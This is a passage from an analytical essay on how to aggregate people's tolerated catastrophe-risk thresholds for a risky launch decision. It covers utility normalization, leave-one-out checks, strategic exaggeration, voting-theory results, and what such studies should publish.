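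| 0.7 | Any risk below 100% | 3 | Any risk below 100% |
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

In the last column, higher risk aversion still lowers the tolerated risk, but by much less. Most of the fall from 45% to 0.28% comes from an implied value of life that hardly anyone's choices would support.

### Change the unit

The minister can next ask the analysts to multiply one person's original utilities by ten and repeat the whole calculation. If the social threshold changes, they added up utilities without normalizing them. If it stays the same, they either normalized the utilities or used a rule, such as Nash's product, that doesn't require it.

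The word "normalized" doesn't identify the scale, because it can refer to any of the three that gave 77%, 3.2% and 19.9%. Other fields also use it differently. In computational social choice, the branch of computer science that studies voting and the division of goods, researchers often make each person's utilities for all the items add up to one, as Aziz (2019) describes in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*. If catastrophe is set at zero, doing this for catastrophe, pause and success is equivalent to using the scale Sen mentioned, which gave the society of ten a threshold of 26.6%.

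Changing the unit also shows what a single risk parameter leaves out. If nine of ten people in Growiec and Prettner's model have a θ of 1.5 and one has a θ of 1, the threshold is 24% when their utilities are added as the model's formula gives them, 4.8% with range normalization, and 0.5% when an extra dollar today counts equally for everyone. The dollar scale gave the boldest person most of the weight in Greta's society, but here it favours the cautious people because the model makes their lives worth an enormous number of dollars.

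### Remove a person, then a group

Leaving one person out can reveal that person's weight even if the analysts never publish it. If removing Carl lowers the social threshold by Δ, his share of the total weight is

s = Δ / (Δ + x_Carl − x*).

On the present-life scale, removing him lowers the threshold from 77.1% to 13.5%, so Δ is 63.6 points. His own threshold is 19.9 points above the original 77.1%. His share is therefore 63.6/(63.6 + 19.9), or 76%.

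Removing people one at a time can miss the combined influence of a group. On the equal-gain scale, leaving out one of the six cautious people raises the threshold only from 3.2% to 3.4%, which makes the result look robust. Leaving out all six raises it to 36%, about eleven times as high. Removing six of ten people would change almost any average, but under range normalization the threshold rises from 20% to 47%, or about 2.4 times as high. The minister should compare these two increases before concluding that the group has too much influence.

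### Change the list of outcomes

Including a 1,400-year life that no launch could deliver lowered Jack and Bob's threshold from 26% to 4.6%, so the minister should ask for the result with and without such outcomes. The minister should also ask whether listing the same outcome twice changes the result. If the analysts list the pause twice, the range-normalized threshold stays at 19.9%, but the threshold under the method that makes utilities add up to one rises from 26.6% to 31.5%. Analysts who use a method that is sensitive to duplicates should justify it on grounds other than convenience.

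### Ask who gains by exaggerating

The calculations so far use people's thresholds as reported. Bostrom notes that people may adjust what they say to fit social norms, and some will exaggerate to get their way. On the present-life scale, one person who claims a threshold of 99.9% can raise the threshold for the society of ten to about 99%. On the equal-gain scale, a cautious person who claims 0.001% can lower it to 0.01%.

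Range normalization limits how much one person can shift the average, but a small shift can still change the decision. Suppose everyone knows that a project carries a 25% risk. Honest reports average 19.9%, so society rejects it. Ann would accept up to 30%, so she wants it to go ahead. If she alone claims 100%, the average rises to 26.9% and the project passes. The six cautious people can't reverse this because each can lower their report by only two points, from 2% to 0%. Even if all six do so, the average only falls to 25.7%.

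If the six cautious people all claim they would accept no more than 0% risk and the other four all claim 100%, the average is 40%, so a launch with a 25% risk passes even though six of the ten people oppose it. On the 0-to-1 scale, that launch is worth 0.75 to everybody. An opponent who exaggerates can rate the pause at 1, only 0.25 above the launch, but a supporter can rate it at 0, which is 0.75 below. One exaggerating supporter therefore offsets three exaggerating opponents. When everyone exaggerates, a project passes if the share of people who support it is greater than its risk.

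If everyone in the society of ten exaggerates, the highest risk at which the project passes is 30%, the moderates' own threshold, rather than the 19.9% that applies when people report honestly. Above 30%, only Carl still favours the project, so it fails.

Society would end up at 30% even if people had to agree on a threshold before anyone proposed a project. The cautious people would claim 0% and Carl 100%, and the moderates would adjust their claims until the average was what they wanted.

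### What voting research adds

Range voting has a similar weakness. Voters rate every candidate on a fixed scale, and the candidate with the highest total wins. *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) gives an example in which 98 of 99 voters rate A one point above B on a scale from 0 to 100, while the last voter gives A 0 and B 100. B wins by two points. The last voter's ratings might be sincere, but the paper points out that a strategic supporter of B would vote the same way.

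Range normalization would prevent this result by stretching the other 98 voters' preferences to the full scale, but this works only because there are two candidates. Once catastrophe is also included, a person's utilities for a launch and a pause can again be close, which lets the person exaggerate the difference between them.

Exaggeration is also easy. In *Why Condorcet Consistency is Essential* (2017), six strategic voters out of 99 are enough to overturn a landslide between two candidates, without having to guess how anyone else will vote. *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (2020) accordingly models strategic range voters as giving 100 to every option they approve of and 0 to the rest.

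Nuñez and Laslier (2010), in *Overstating*, find that strategic voters overstate their preferences in large elections with many candidates, but needn't when there are few voters. *Preference Intensity Representation* adds that two voting rules that add up scores are strategically equivalent in large elections if they allow the same extreme ballots. A national survey with a scale from 0 to 100 might therefore reveal little more than a yes-or-no question would if people expect their answers to decide the policy.

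The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that any voting rule that always picks one winner from three or more possible winners either gives one person all the power or sometimes rewards a false ballot. Rules for narrower problems can avoid this. In a majority vote on a single project, nobody gains by lying. When the median report sets a general threshold, nobody gains by exaggerating, provided each person wants the result as close as possible to their own preferred threshold. Both methods would limit the society of ten to a 2% risk, but they ignore how strongly anyone feels.

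Drawing one person at random to decide also gives people no reason to misstate their preferences. But one time in ten the draw would pick Carl, who would approve a project with a 90% risk.

Researchers in computational social choice accept some manipulation and try to limit it. Aziz's reasons for normalizing utilities include giving everyone an equal say and preventing people from overshadowing others with enormous claims. Normalizing also helps researchers prove how close a voting rule comes to the highest possible total utility, because they can't prove much if one person's utilities could be a million times as large as everyone else's.

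Aziz adds a justification that doesn't require comparing people. If an option achieves 90% of the highest normalized total, then no other option can give everyone more than about 1.11 times as much utility, whatever unit each person uses. This guarantee doesn't help with the 25% project, because the four supporters prefer the launch and the six opponents prefer the pause, so neither option is better for everyone.

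False reports don't always lead to a bad result. In *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, Sobel studies people who divide goods and can misstate their utilities. One possible outcome is the division that a competitive market would produce if everyone started with equal income. But a launch can't be divided like this, so Carl and Bob can't each take the part they value most.

The minister can at least recalculate the result with every supporter set to 100% and every opponent set to 0%. If the decision stays the same, exaggeration by everyone wouldn't have changed it. The minister should also check whether exaggeration by only one side would change it.

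### What a study should publish

Others can redo the sum if the analysts publish:

- each group's size and thresholds, and the exact question people answered, including whether it concerned their own lives or everyone's;
- the risk estimates people had in mind when they answered, and whether they knew which project the answers would affect;
- every outcome on the list, each group's utility for it, and the reason for the chosen zero and unit;
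- each group's share of the total weight;
- the plain average of the thresholds, and the result without each group;
- for a model with no survey behind it, the value of a year of life that its parameters imply;
- the result if supporters, opponents or both exaggerate as much as the method allows.
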